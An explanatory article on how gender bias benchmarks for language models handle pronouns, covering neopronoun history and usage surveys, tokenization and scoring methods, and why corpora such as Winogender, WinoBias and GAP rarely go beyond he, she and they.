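# Neopronouns in gender bias benchmarks for language technology

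## Pronouns, grammatical gender and how bias benchmarks work

Gender bias benchmarks are standard tests of whether language technology, such as translation software, search engines and chatbots, treats people differently because of gender. Many of them swap pronouns. For example, a researcher writes a sentence about a nurse, uses *she* in one copy and *he* in another, and checks whether a system handles both equally well. Some people go by neopronouns, such as *xe*, *ze* or *fae*, which are third-person singular pronouns that are newer and less established than *she*, *he* and singular *they* (*they* for one person). Few benchmarks include any pronouns beyond those three.

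### The forms of a pronoun

An English third-person pronoun changes with its job in the sentence. It has five forms, and the five together make a pronoun set, which goes by the name of its first form. Hossain, Dev and Singh (2023), in *MISGENDERED*, a test of whether language models use the pronouns that a person has declared, list these four sets among others:

| Set | Subject (___ laughed) | Object (I saw ___) | Dependent possessive (___ coat) | Independent possessive (the coat is ___) | Reflexive (as in "Sam hurt ___") |
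|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | he | him | his | his | himself |
| she | she | her | her | hers | herself |
| they | they | them | their | theirs | themself |
| xe | xe | xem | xyr | xyrs | xemself |

The two oldest singular sets, *he* and *she*, each use one word in two cells (*his* and *her*), while *they* and *xe* have a different word in every cell. Usage also varies within a set, so anyone who builds a test has to pick one version. Many speakers prefer *themselves* to *themself*, and Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023) give the possessive of *xe* as *xir* in *Tokenization Matters*, while Hossain and colleagues give *xyr*.

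*They* takes a plural verb even when it refers to one person ("they were late"), while *xe* takes a singular verb, like *he* and *she* ("xe was late"). *They* began as a plural pronoun and kept its plural verb when English speakers started using it for single people in the fourteenth century. *You* also takes a plural verb when it refers to one person, as in "you were late".

This small difference complicates testing, because putting *they* into a sentence containing *was* means changing the verb too. When Gautam, Steuer and colleagues (2024) revised the widely used Winogender test to create *WINOPRON*, they found that 17% of the original sentence patterns needed altering for this reason. For subject pronouns, they wrote past-tense sentences without *was* or *were*, so that *he knew*, *they knew* and *xe knew* all work.

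### Gender in words and gender in people

It is easy to confuse a noun's grammatical gender, the gender a word conveys about a person, the person's own gender, and the pronouns the person uses.

Grammatical gender is a system of agreement in which each noun belongs to a class and the words around it have to match. In German, a male vet is *der Tierarzt* and a female vet is *die Tierärztin*, while English uses *the vet* for everyone. *GRUFF* (Mewes, Lauscher and Gautam, 2026), a German pronoun test, explains that the article, noun and pronoun must all agree. An object's grammatical gender is unrelated to being male or female (the German word for "table" is masculine), so *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translation, limits the measurement of bias to nouns for living beings. Linguists generally hold that English has no grammatical gender, though some dispute it.

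A word can also convey the gender of its referent, the person it stands for. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (Cao and Daumé, 2019) divides this into lexical and referential gender. Lexical gender belongs to the word itself, as with *mother* or *Mrs.*, whether or not it refers to a particular person. In "every son loves his parents", there is no particular son, but speakers choose *his* because *son* is a masculine word. Referential gender requires an actual person, such as the vet in "the vet said she was tired", whose gender *she* conveys. Cao and Daumé also place *he*, singular *they* and neopronouns under referential gender, and they allow "gender-indefinite" as a value alongside female and male.

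A person's gender depends on society and experience, not vocabulary. Cao and Daumé use *social gender* for the roles and traits that a society imposes on people. For example, many people who hear that someone's cousin is a librarian will picture a woman, although neither *cousin* nor *librarian* is a feminine word. Gender identity is a person's own experience of gender, which may differ from what society expects.

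A person's pronouns indicate how that person wants others to refer to them. People can change their names and pronouns to reflect who they are, whereas convention determines that a cat is called a *cat*. *A Bayesian account of pronoun and neopronoun acquisition* (2025) builds this difference into a model of how speakers learn pronouns.

A person's gender and pronoun cannot be reliably inferred from each other, as two invented vets illustrate. Dana is a woman who uses *they*. Robin is non-binary, meaning that Robin's gender is not simply male or female, and uses *he*. In "Dana said they were tired", the pronoun is correct but does not indicate Dana's gender. In "Robin said he was tired", the pronoun is also correct, but most readers will wrongly take Robin for a man. Software that guessed gender from pronouns would fail on both vets. So would software that guessed pronouns from gender, since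 it would write *she* for Dana and probably *they* for Robin. German adds a difficulty if colleagues call Dana *die Tierärztin*, because the feminine noun favours *sie* (she), whatever pronoun Dana prefers.

Hossain and colleagues warn against inferring a person's gender from their pronouns, since someone who uses *she* may not be a woman, and someone who uses *xe* may be a woman or a man. Cao and Daumé mention men who perform drag and go by *she* on stage and *he* off it. Some papers also use separate terms for words and people. *GKnow* (2026), a dataset for distinguishing gender bias from factual knowledge about gender, uses *masculine* and *feminine* for the property of words. Cao and Daumé avoid gender labels for pronouns and name the pronoun instead.

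### Corpora, templates and tokens

A corpus is a body of text collected for some purpose. A language model first learns from a pre-training corpus, which is very large and comes mostly from the web and books. Researchers test the model on a much smaller evaluation corpus. A benchmark is an evaluation corpus with a fixed scoring rule, which makes the scores of different systems comparable.

Many bias benchmarks consist of templates, which are sentences with slots for a name, an occupation or a pronoun. A program fills the slots in many ways to make test items. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, call templates the dominant method for measuring bias in language models. Templates let researchers isolate the effect of a pronoun, because if two sentences differ only in the pronoun, any difference in the result must come from it. But templates are artificial, and a model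 can behave differently on the longer, messier text that people write.

Many of these benchmarks test coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. Readers do this without noticing when they take *he* to mean the brother in "Maria phoned her brother because he was ill". A search engine or a summarizer has to do it too, to attribute facts to the right person.

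Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into units called tokens. This step, tokenization, matters more for neopronouns than for other words. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often, until the list of tokens reaches a chosen size. As a result, rare words stay in pieces while frequent words become single tokens. The tokenizer that Ovalle and colleagues examined kept *he*, *she*, *her*, *his* and *xe* whole, but split *xem* into *x* and *em*, and *faer* into *fa* and *er*.

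### Two ways of scoring a language model

At each point in a text, a language model computes a raw score *z* for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(token | text so far) = e^(z of that token) ÷ sum of e^z over all tokens

Probability-based scoring uses these numbers directly. In one item from Hossain and colleagues, the text gives Aamari's pronouns as *xe/xem/xyr/xyrs/xemself*, says that Aamari was very stoic, and leaves a gap before "rarely showed any emotion". The researchers fill the gap with the subject form of each of eleven pronoun sets and take the most probable version as the model's answer. The name is not among the options, so the model cannot repeat it instead of using a pronoun. For GPT-J, an open model from 2021, the most probable version used *he*.

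Tokenization complicates the comparison because a model may split a neopronoun into several tokens. Suppose a model gives *him* a probability of 0.05. For *xem*, it gives *x* 0.02, and then *em* 0.5 once *x* is in place. Multiplying the two probabilities gives *xem* a score of 0.01, lower than *him*. Taking their geometric mean, which is equivalent to averaging their logarithms, gives *xem* 0.1, higher than *him*. Mewes and colleagues average over the tokens of the whole sentence because their German pronouns differ in how many tokens they take. But averaging can inflate the score of a rare word, since its second half is often easy to predict from its first. Neither method is neutral, so a benchmark paper needs to report which one it uses.

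In generation-based scoring, the researcher instead gives the model an opening and checks the pronouns in its continuation. In an example from *Agree to Disagree?* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2025), the opening refers to an actor, Jaime, as *they*, but a small Llama model continued with a sentence in which "she played the role of the main character". This is misgendering, which means referring to someone with words that do not match how that person is gendered or wishes to be referred to. Generation-based scoring is closer to what a chatbot's user sees, but the output is harder to mark. A common shortcut checks only the first pronoun in the continuation, which may refer to somebody else, and a model may also avoid pronouns altogether.

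Subramonian and colleagues converted three misgendering datasets so that each could be scored both from a model's probabilities and from the text it writes, then tested six models on *he*, *she*, *they* and *xe*. The two methods disagreed on 20.2% of items overall and on 24.2% of those with *xe*. On the items from Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the two methods' verdicts ranged from about −0.05 to 0.18 across models and pronouns, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. Even where the two methods gave similar totals, the model mostly failed on different sentences under each, so a high score from probabilities is weak evidence about what the same model will write.

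### A Winogender item from start to finish

Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, built the Winogender test from pairs of templates. Each has an occupation, a second person and a pronoun. One pair concerns a paramedic:

- The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though ___ knew it was too late.
- The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though ___ was/were already dead.

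The two sentences are identical up to the gap, and only the ending determines who the pronoun refers to. The paramedic is the one who knew, and the passenger is the one who was dead. Both answers stay the same whether the gap is filled with *she*, *he* or *they*. Rudinger and colleagues checked this with human readers, and the majority gave the intended answer on 718 of 720 finished sentences. A system that answers correctly with *he* and wrongly with *she* is therefore using the pronoun's gender when it should be using the ending.

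Of the three coreference systems tested, the oldest, a set of hand-written rules, gave different answers to 68% of the *he*/*she* pairs, compared with 28% for a statistical system and 13% for a neural one. The rule-based system linked *he* to the occupation 72% of the time and *she* only 29% of the time, although the correct rate was 50% for both.

To connect such gaps with stereotypes, Rudinger and colleagues used US employment figures to pick out what they called "gotcha" sentences, where the pronoun goes against the expected gender. One example is a sentence that refers to a librarian as *he*, since most American librarians are women. All three systems were less accurate on these sentences. The neural system's accuracy with *she* fell from 50.8% to 36.7%.

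Researchers can test a general language model on the same items. In *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's team gave its models a Winogender sentence about a nurse and a patient, followed by "'His' refers to", and compared the probabilities of "the nurse" and "the patient" as continuations. The largest model scored 81.7% with *they*, 78.8% with *she* and 72.1% with *he*, but 63.3% on the gotcha sentences with *he*. The team concluded that, for *he* and *she*, the model was probably relying on the occupation's majority gender instead of the evidence in the sentence.

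That reading is plausible for *he* and *she*, where employment figures independently support it. Results for *they* are harder to interpret. It was the easiest pronoun for Meta's model, but the older systems often linked it to neither person, and Rudinger and colleagues suspected that its plural meaning caused this. A low score on a pronoun can come from a stereotype, an ambiguity in the grammar, or a system's failure to treat the word as a pronoun at all, and accuracy alone does not distinguish these causes. Rudinger and colleagues also noted that their test can reveal bias but cannot prove that a system has none.

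Even so, the survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) credits Winogender with "perfect representational balance across gender categories", which is true only if there are three categories. Recent work often includes no more than three. Sabir and colleagues compared only *he* and *she* when they ran Winogender in 2026, and *ProText* (2026), a new benchmark of longer texts, has masculine, feminine and *they/them* versions.

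Gautam and colleagues added a fourth pronoun, *xe*, to *he*, *she* and *they*. They scored systems with F1, a number out of 100 that combines the share of a system's links that are correct with the share of the correct links it finds. LingMess, a specialized coreference system, scored 79.2 with *he*, 76.3 with *she*, 67.5 with *they* and 8.5 with *xe*. FLAN-T5-xl, a general language model, scored between 88.0 and 90.6 on all four. Without *xe*, LingMess would have looked only somewhat weaker than FLAN-T5-xl, with a moderate problem with *they*.

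## How people use neopronouns

*Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns* (Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy, 2022) gave language technology researchers their first systematic overview of English third-person pronouns. It defines neopronouns as new sets of pronouns that are not, or not yet, widely established. *Xe* and *fae* clearly fit this definition. Other cases are harder to classify, because people can use an old word in a new way and a new word can become ordinary.

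English speakers have long used singular *they* for an unknown person, as in "Who was at the door? They left a note." More recently, many non-binary people have adopted it as their own pronoun. Because English speakers already know its forms, and dictionaries and style guides increasingly support this use, Lauscher and colleagues class *they* as a gender-neutral pronoun rather than a neopronoun.

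*It* is an old pronoun for things and animals, but some people now choose it for themselves. Organisations disagree about whether it is a neopronoun. Gender Census (2025), an annual online survey of people who are not always and only a woman or a man, groups *it* with the established pronouns. The Trevor Project's *Pronoun Usage and Mental Health Impacts of Pronoun Respect*, a report on transgender and non-binary young people, lists *it/its* as a neopronoun alongside *xe* and *ze*. The classification affects any total for neopronoun use, since 22.8% of people in the 2025 survey were happy for others to call them *it*, compared with 8.8% for *xe*. If a neopronoun has to be a newer word than *he*, *she* and *they*, then *it* does not qualify. Either way, *it* would be awkward to test, because readers first assume that the word refers to an object.

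Whether a word counts as a neopronoun depends on the language and the year. English *thon* and *ze* date from the nineteenth century, but they still count because they are newer than *he*, *she* and *they*, and because few people use them. Swedish *hen*, by contrast, was invented in 1966 as an alternative to *han* (he) and *hon* (she), and is now common enough that Swedish writers no longer need to explain it.

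### Nearly two centuries of invented pronouns

The first people to invent English pronouns mostly wanted a singular pronoun for writing about a person whose sex was unknown. From the eighteenth century, most grammarians condemned singular *they* as an error and preferred *he* for everyone, although by the 1780s some writers were complaining that *he* left out women.

In 1841 Francis Augustus Brewster, an American doctor, proposed *e*, *es* and *em* in a self-published grammar book. This is the earliest set of invented English pronouns that historians have found. Between 1858 and 1912 other people proposed about 70 more, and some of them independently came up with the same word. One was *ze*, which a writer known only as J. W. L. suggested in an American magazine in 1864.

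*Thon* came closest to success. Charles Crozat Converse, a lawyer and hymn composer, formed it from *that one*, possibly as early as 1858, and began promoting it in 1884. Some language experts praised it, while doubters worried readers would confuse it with *thou*. It entered one major American dictionary in 1897 and another in 1934, but hardly anyone used it, and Merriam-Webster removed it in 1961.

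Several people independently invented versions of what are now called Spivak pronouns:

| Year | Who | Subject | Object | Dependent possessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | James Rogers, in a magazine editorial | e | em | es |
| 1975 | Christine Elverson, in a competition | ey | em | eir |
| 1983 | Michael Spivak, in a typesetting manual | E | Em | Eir |
| 1991 | LambdaMOO, an online text-based world | e | em | eir |

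Elverson dropped the *th* from *they*, *them* and *their*, and won a contest held by a Chicago business association. Spivak, a mathematician, used a similar set with capital letters. Roger Crew, a programmer, created the LambdaMOO version while adding some extra genders to test the software's pronoun code. To Crew's surprise, players adopted the one called "spivak" and mostly ignored the others.

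These near-duplicates can still be ambiguous. Elverson's set and the LambdaMOO set differ only in the subject form, so "I saw em" could belong to either, or could be a casual spelling of "I saw them". The subject form *ze* is also ambiguous, since some people pair it with *zir* and others with *hir*. A researcher who reports a result for "ze" needs to give the other forms too.

*Xe* is usually dated to the early 1970s. By the 1990s, writers were also using invented pronouns for particular people whose gender was neither male nor female. Kate Bornstein used *ze/hir* for a character in the 1996 novel *Nearly Roadkill*. The activist Leslie Feinberg accepted *ze*, *she* or *he* depending on the context, and said in 2006 that *ze* stops people from making assumptions about someone they have just met. The word *neopronoun* appeared only in the 2010s.

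This shift changed what counts as a mistake. Converse wanted a word for sentences like "everyone loves ___ mother", where any neutral pronoun would be correct. But if Sam has asked for *xe*, calling Sam *they* is a mistake even though *they* is neutral.

### From coined words to emoji

Lauscher and colleagues sort neopronouns by where the forms come from. Four of their types can be written with ordinary letters and numbers:

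| Type | Example set | In a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Coined | ze/zir/zir/zirs/zirself | Ze forgot zir coat. |
| Nounself | star/star/stars/stars/starself | Star forgot stars coat. |
| Numberself | 0/0/0s/0s/0self | 0 forgot 0s coat. |
| Nameself | John/John/Johns/Johns/Johnself | John forgot Johns coat. |

Coined sets are the oldest type and the one researchers test most often. Besides *ze*, *xe* and the Spivak family, an early version of the paper by Lauscher and colleagues lists *ae/aer*, *co/cos* and *ve/vis*.

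Nounself pronouns come from an existing word, usually a noun, that matters to the person who uses them. They seem to have first appeared in 2013, on the blogging site Tumblr. Examples are *kitten/kittenself* and *vamp/vampself*. Some users are *otherkin*, people who do not think of themselves as entirely human, and they often choose a pronoun to match that identity. Such a pronoun may not indicate gender at all, in which case a dataset that assigns every pronoun a gender cannot label it correctly.

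*Xem* is hard for software because it is a rare string of letters. A nounself pronoun such as *star* is hard because the word is common but almost always a noun, so a program has to recognise that it is being used as a pronoun.

Emojiself pronouns use one or more emoji in place of a word and add *-self* for the reflexive. People intend them for writing only. Lauscher and colleagues found no academic description of emojiself pronouns while working on their overview, but they found the pronouns on Tumblr, Twitter, Reddit and community wikis. One Twitter user had complained that LinkedIn's pronoun field would not accept them.

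### People with several sets, or none

People also differ in how many pronoun sets they use. Lauscher and colleagues formalize this as a person having *n* pronoun sets, where *n* can be zero, one or more.

Someone who uses two or more sets of pronouns may be equally happy with each, or may want different ones in different situations. A genderfluid person, whose gender changes over time, may go by *she* one week and *xe* the next. Some people like others to alternate between sets, even within a sentence, as in "Alex said she had lost xyr keys". Most coreference systems would treat *she* and *xyr* as referring to two people.

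People who prefer mirrored pronouns are referred to by whatever pronoun the speaker goes by. If Lee prefers mirrored pronouns, Kim, who uses *they*, calls Lee *they*, and Andrea, who uses *she*, calls Lee *she*. It is not obvious which pronouns two people with mirrored pronouns would use for each other. When the organiser of the Gender Census asked about this online, someone replied that such people often have a fallback pronoun.

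An auxiliary set is a second set of pronouns that others can use if they find the first set difficult. Someone with emojiself pronouns needs an auxiliary set for conversation, because nobody can pronounce the emoji.

Some people want others to refer to them without pronouns, which can be done by repeating their name ("Sam forgot Sam's coat") or rephrasing the sentence. In the 2025 survey, 14.4% of participants chose "avoid pronouns / use name as pronoun", more than chose any single neopronoun.

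Most benchmarks give each person one fixed pronoun set, which suits many users of *xe* but excludes people who use more than one set. Writing test items for these people would also be difficult. In 2024 the Gender Census tried asking how people wanted others to choose between their pronouns, but dropped the question because the answers varied too much from person to person to present coherently.

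### Who uses which pronouns

The most detailed figures come from the Gender Census, but they are not estimates for the general population. A volunteer runs the survey and promotes it entirely through social media and word of mouth. Participants choose to take part and must confirm that they do not fit wholly into the category of woman or man. The 2025 survey had 43,096 usable responses, 52.8% of them from the United States, and three-quarters of participants were 30 or younger. Gender Census (2026) had a record 55,795 responses, and about 19% of participants were 31 or older.

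The 2025 survey asked people which pronouns they were happy for others to use for them in English, and they could choose as many as they liked:

| Pronoun | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| they | 75.0% |
| he | 40.6% |
| she | 34.1% |
| it | 22.8% |
| avoid pronouns / use name | 14.4% |
| xe | 8.8% |
| fae | 6.2% |
| ze/zir | 5.7% |
| ey (Elverson) | 4.4% |
| e (Spivak) | 3.9% |
| star | 3.5% |
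| thon | 2.0% |

In total, 32.9% of participants selected or typed in at least one neopronoun. They were asked to suppose that everyone accepted all pronouns and found them easy to learn, so the figure reflects what they would like under ideal conditions, not how many go by neopronouns in daily life.

Most participants who would accept a neopronoun would also accept *they*, *he* or *she*. Only 8.9% of participants wanted none of those three, so at least 24% must have accepted both a neopronoun and one of the three. Software limited to these three pronouns has no acceptable option for that 8.9%, although some of them may want *it* or no pronoun instead of a neopronoun.

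Whether a pronoun set has a checkbox on the form also affects its ranking. *Ae/aer* had a checkbox in 2024, and 3.8% of participants ticked it. In 2025 the organiser removed the box, and only 0.53% typed the set in. *Ze/hir* fell from 3.2% to 0.46% for the same reason, while *star* was chosen about ten times as often once it had a box. The table therefore does not establish that *star* is more popular than *ae*, and a benchmark built on the "top five neopronouns" would partly reflect which sets had checkboxes.

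Long-term trends are more reliable for pronoun sets that have kept their checkboxes. *Xe* fell slightly, from 9.7% in 2016 to 8.8% in 2025, while *fae* rose from 4.1% to 6.2%. *It* has changed the most since 2019, when it was at 4.4%. Participants aged 30 or under were slightly more than twice as likely as older ones to type in a neopronoun.

Random samples avoid self-selection, but they are small. In 2023, KFF, a US health policy organisation, and the Washington Post published a survey of 515 transgender, non-binary and gender non-conforming adults in the United States. The Washington Post's *Most trans adults say transitioning made them more satisfied with their lives* called it one of the largest randomized samples of its kind. KFF found that 48% of respondents used *they*, and about a third used some combination of *they*, *she* and *he*.

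The 48% is well below the 75% in the Gender Census. Part of the gap probably reflects a real difference between the groups surveyed, because the KFF sample included trans men and trans women who are wholly men or women, and the Gender Census excludes them. KFF also asked which pronouns people use, whereas the Gender Census asked which ones they would be happy with.

This sample is too small to show much about individual neopronouns. If 5% of the 515 used one, about 26 people would be spread over many different sets. In a larger online survey of LGBTQ people aged 13 to 24, which the Trevor Project published in 2020, 4% used neopronouns. That group included many who are gay or bisexual but not transgender, so the figure is not comparable with the Gender Census either. Neopronoun users are clearly a minority even among gender-diverse people, and no good estimate exists for everyone else.

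### What a search of Reddit found

Surveys record which pronouns people say they want. To see whether neopronouns also appear in ordinary online writing, Lauscher and colleagues searched about 127 million lines of text from Reddit threads from 2010 to 2021.

No complete list of neopronouns exists, so the researchers searched for words ending in *-self* or *-selves*, since nearly every set has a reflexive form with one of those endings. They then removed common words such as *yourself*, *ourselves* and plural *themselves*, along with other frequent matches such as *urself* and *do-it-yourself*. This left 9,075 distinct forms with 74,768 mentions in total.

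A few forms made up much of that total. *Themself* alone had 24,697 mentions, about a third, while *xemself* had 24. The vast majority of forms, including *peachself*, appeared only once.

Many of the 9,075 forms were false matches, such as *non-self*, a concept in Buddhist philosophy. Lauscher and colleagues also mention *tomyself*, a misspelling of "to myself". One writer complaining about a video game used *meowself* to mean "myself", as part of a running joke about cats. The researchers did not remove or count the false matches because they only wanted to show that neopronouns occur in real conversations. The search supports that conclusion, but it cannot show how often people use them. It also missed every sentence that used *xe*, *xem* or *xyr* without the reflexive, and reflexives are much rarer than subject forms.

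Some genuine matches used a neopronoun simply to refer to someone. In a forum for the partners of transgender people, one person described a difficult conversation with a partner who "maybe feel better about zirself" after some tea. Many other threads with nounself pronouns were about the pronouns themselves. One person accepted *ze* and *xe* but objected strongly to *ghostself* and *meowself*. Another offered *bunself* as an option and immediately added that it was a joke. A third used *zirself* in a mocking post and then drew attention to it.

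Sentences that mock neopronouns are a serious problem for anyone collecting training or test data. In a sentence that mocks *bunself*, the word often does not refer to anybody, so a program learns little from it about how to use the pronoun for a person, and may instead learn to associate such words with jokes and arguments. A raw count of neopronouns in a corpus therefore overstates how many useful examples it contains.

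### Are pronouns an open class?

Linguists divide words into open classes, such as nouns, which readily gain new members, and closed classes, such as pronouns and prepositions, which rarely do. Lauscher and colleagues argue that nounself, emojiself and nameself pronouns turn English pronouns into an open class.

Their best evidence is that the newer types follow a rule. Given a noun such as *star*, anyone can produce all five forms by adding *-s* and *-self*, just as anyone can form the past tense of a new verb. People evidently do this often. Participants in the 2025 Gender Census entered 2,259 different neopronoun sets, of which 1,760 (78%) appeared only once. Nameself pronouns alone could supply as many sets as there are names. If people can keep forming new sets this way, no fixed list can be complete, and software needs a way to handle pronouns that are not on it.

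The case against calling pronouns an open class is that linguists called them closed because speakers as a whole do not adopt invented ones. The history of English largely supports this view. People have coined more than 200 gender-neutral pronouns, and none has come into general use, whereas a new noun like *selfie* can spread to most speakers in a few years.

Some of these words may also not be pronouns. In the *John* set, the first four forms are just the name with or without an *s*, so "John forgot Johns coat" could be read as repeating the name. Only *Johnself* is clearly something else. Lauscher and colleagues rely on 2016 work on nounself pronouns by the linguist Miltersen, who acknowledged that these are hard to separate clearly from neopronouns and related phenomena.

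Pronouns are not a closed class in every language. Japanese has formed many of its personal pronouns from ordinary nouns, such as *boku*, a common word for "I" that originally meant "servant". English is at an earlier and less certain stage. People coin new pronouns, especially in some online communities, but most speakers are still very slow to add them. Lauscher and colleagues say it is unclear which of the new types will last.

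A person who has asked for the pronoun *star* does not need the rest of the population to adopt it, so a benchmark should test whether a system can use the pronoun correctly after being told.

### Acceptance and resistance

Speakers accept some new pronouns more readily than others. Laura Hekanaho surveyed English speakers for her doctoral research at the University of Helsinki and found that they accepted singular *they* for a non-binary person more readily than *ze* or *xe*. The Reddit user who accepted *xe* but rejected *ghostself* also distinguished between coined words that look like pronouns and nouns used as pronouns.

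Some resistance to neopronouns is practical, because a pronoun has to be easy to say and hard to mistake for another word. In the 1970s the linguist Lillian Carlton objected that a proposed pronoun pronounced *ee* sounded too much like *he*. Supporters of *ey* later raised the same objection to *e*, since speakers often drop the *h* of *he* in fast speech. *Xe* and *ze* avoid that problem but are unfamiliar, and many people report finding them confusing.

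Other objections are political, and some come from transgender people. Critics of nounself pronouns argue that these pronouns make LGBTQ people look ridiculous, or that they distract from bullying and violence. Supporters reply that established pronouns do not suit everyone and that a new set can give a person something made for them. Some add that neopronouns can help neurodivergent people who struggle to describe their gender in the usual terms.

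Attitudes can change quickly once a word is in regular use, and Sweden is the clearest case. Gustafsson Sendén, Bäck and Lindqvist (2015), in *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language*, found that most Swedes they surveyed in 2012 were negative about *hen*, but attitudes were significantly more positive by 2014. *Hen* had advantages that *xe* lacks. It was a single proposal, it resembled *han* and *hon*, and newspapers and public bodies discussed it at length. English speakers have dozens of competing sets, so each gets far less exposure.

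### Neopronouns in other languages

How easily a new pronoun fits into a language also depends on what else in the sentence has to agree with it. In English, usually nothing does. In French or Spanish, the pronoun may be the smallest part of the change:

| Language | Pronoun | "___ is tired" | What else may need to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | hen | Hen är trött. | Usually nothing |
| Dutch | die | Die is moe. | Some nouns for people |
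| German | xier | Xier ist müde. | Articles and nouns for people |
| French | iel | Iel est fatigué·e. | Articles, adjectives, participles and many nouns |
| Spanish | elle | Elle está cansade. | Articles, adjectives and many nouns |

Swedish is the simplest case because a writer can replace *hon* ("she") with *hen* without changing the rest of the sentence. The adjective *trött* ("tired"), for example, is the same for a woman, a man or anyone else. A researcher can therefore make Swedish test sentences by substitution almost as easily as English ones. The Swedish Academy included *hen* in its dictionary in 2015.

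Dutch speakers have mainly repurposed existing words. *Hen* ordinarily means "them", and *die* means "that one" or "who", but some non-binary people now use them as singular personal pronouns, with *hun* or *diens* as the possessive. These words are closer to English singular *they* than to *xe*, and a strict definition of neopronouns would exclude them. They are still difficult for software, which has to determine whether *hen* refers to one person or several. *Die* is so common in its older uses that counting it gives almost no information about the new one. Swedish *hen* was invented and shares its spelling with the older Dutch word by coincidence.

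German has several competing proposals. Like *er* (he), *xier* changes with its role in the sentence, becoming *xien* as a direct object and *xiem* as an indirect object. *En* is shorter and has the possessive *ens*. Neither solves the problem of gendered nouns such as *der Lehrer* and *die Lehrerin* (the male and the female teacher). One group of reformers pairs *en* with a new article and a new noun ending, which gives *de Lehrere*. Others write *Lehrer\*in*, with an asterisk to include everyone.

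French *iel* blends *il* (he) and *elle* (she). The dictionary *Le Robert* added it to its online edition in 2021, which provoked a public argument. The French Academy had condemned the word a few years earlier. Because French adjectives and participles agree with the subject in gender, someone who writes "iel est" must choose between *fatigué* and *fatiguée* (tired), or combine them as *fatigué·e*. These forms sound the same, so speakers don't have to choose between them, but they do have to choose between *content* and *contente* (pleased), which sound different.

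Spanish speakers who use *elle* often give nouns and adjectives a third gender ending, *-e*. A man is *cansado* (tired), a woman is *cansada*, and a person who uses *elle* is *cansade*. Likewise, "the child" becomes *le niñe*. These forms are regular and easy to pronounce, but they add a new form to thousands of nouns and adjectives. If a model writes "elle está cansada", a test that checks only the pronoun will mark the sentence correct, even though the adjective is feminine.

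## Why gender bias corpora stop at he, she and they

The table below lists seven corpora for measuring gender bias, four from 2018 and 2019 and three from 2025 and 2026. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution: Evaluation and Debiasing Methods* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced WinoBias, which appeared at the same time as Winogender and resembles it, but gives both people in each sentence an occupation. *Mind the GAP* (Webster, Recasens and colleagues, 2018) presented GAP, a collection of Wikipedia passages in which a pronoun could plausibly refer to either of two named people. WinoMT combines Winogender and WinoBias into a test of translation from English. *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (Sabir and Sharma, 2025) introduced GenderLexicon, built to measure the influence of verbs and objects as well as occupations. A typical sentence is "The chef mentioned that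 the recipe was crafted by him".

| Corpus | Year | Size | Source of the text | Pronoun classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | 2018 | 3,160 sentences | Researchers | he, she |
| Winogender | 2018 | 720 sentences | Researchers | he, she, they |
| GAP | 2018 | 8,908 pronoun–name pairs | Wikipedia | he, she |
| WinoMT | 2019 | About 3,900 sentences | WinoBias and Winogender | he, she, some they |
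| GenderLexicon | 2025 | 2,511 sentences | ChatGPT, with human corrections | he, she, they |
| GKnow | 2026 | 91,490 prompts | Templates, partly from earlier work | he, she (they only as an extra answer) |
| ProText | 2026 | 640 short texts | 100 paid writers | he, she, they, no pronoun |

None of the seven corpora has a neopronoun class. WinoBias, GAP and GKnow have two classes, and the other four include *they* in at least some of their sentences. Three classes is the usual limit, but a few corpora go further, including the one in which Gautam and colleagues added *xe*.

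Even where a corpus contains *they*, the results may leave it out. To compare occupations, Rudinger and colleagues took the percentage of *she* sentences in which a system linked the pronoun to the occupation and subtracted the percentage for *he*, leaving out *they*. GenderLexicon has 837 sentences in three versions each, ending in *him*, *her* or *them*, but Sabir and Sharma report gender bias as a split between men and women (for GPT-4o, 0.72 to 0.27). They use the *them* sentences to study ethnicity, because a neutral pronoun keeps gender out of the comparison. Of the three newest corpora, only ProText has been used to report how often models choose the wrong pronoun for someone called *they*.

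*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) covers 304 papers on gender bias in language technology and concludes that most treat gender as having two values. Hannah Devinney and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2022 from 200 articles. In *Queer NLP*, Weber, Wang and colleagues (2026) summarise that survey as finding that most of the field's ideas of gender were binary and assumed that people's gender matches the sex recorded at their birth. Both surveys describe research now several years old, but GenderLexicon and GKnow show that the two-value approach is still in use.

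### Bias as a gap between men and women

Many researchers define gender bias in a way that requires exactly two groups. In WinoBias, a sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun matches the majority gender of the occupation (a nurse called *she*) and anti-stereotypical if it does not (a nurse called *he*). Zhao and colleagues measure the gap in F1 between the two kinds of sentence:

bias = F1 on pro-stereotypical sentences − F1 on anti-stereotypical sentences

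A neural system from 2017 scored 76.0 and 49.4 on the harder sentences, a gap of 26.6 points. A system passes only if the gap disappears. Webster and colleagues use a ratio instead:

bias = F1 on feminine pronouns ÷ F1 on masculine pronouns

Here 1 means equal performance. An older rule-based system scored 45.5 on feminine pronouns and 55.4 on masculine ones, which gives 0.82.

Neither formula has an obvious place for *xe*. Referring to a nurse as *xe* neither fits a stereotype nor reverses one. GAP's users could divide the score for *xe* by the score for *he*, but they would then have several bias figures and would have to agree on a baseline pronoun.

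This is an inconvenience more than a barrier, because other definitions work with any number of pronouns. Sabir and Sharma calculate each pronoun's share of the total in a given context:

share of pronoun *g* = count for *g* ÷ sum of the counts for all pronouns in the set

The formula allows more than two pronouns, but they apply it only to the masculine and feminine ones. Gautam and colleagues look for sentence pairs that a system solves with one pronoun and fails with another. Only the pronoun changes, so it probably causes the failure. The comparison works equally well for *he* and *she* or for *they* and *xe*. Researchers who keep to a two-way formula mostly do so because they set out to compare men with women.

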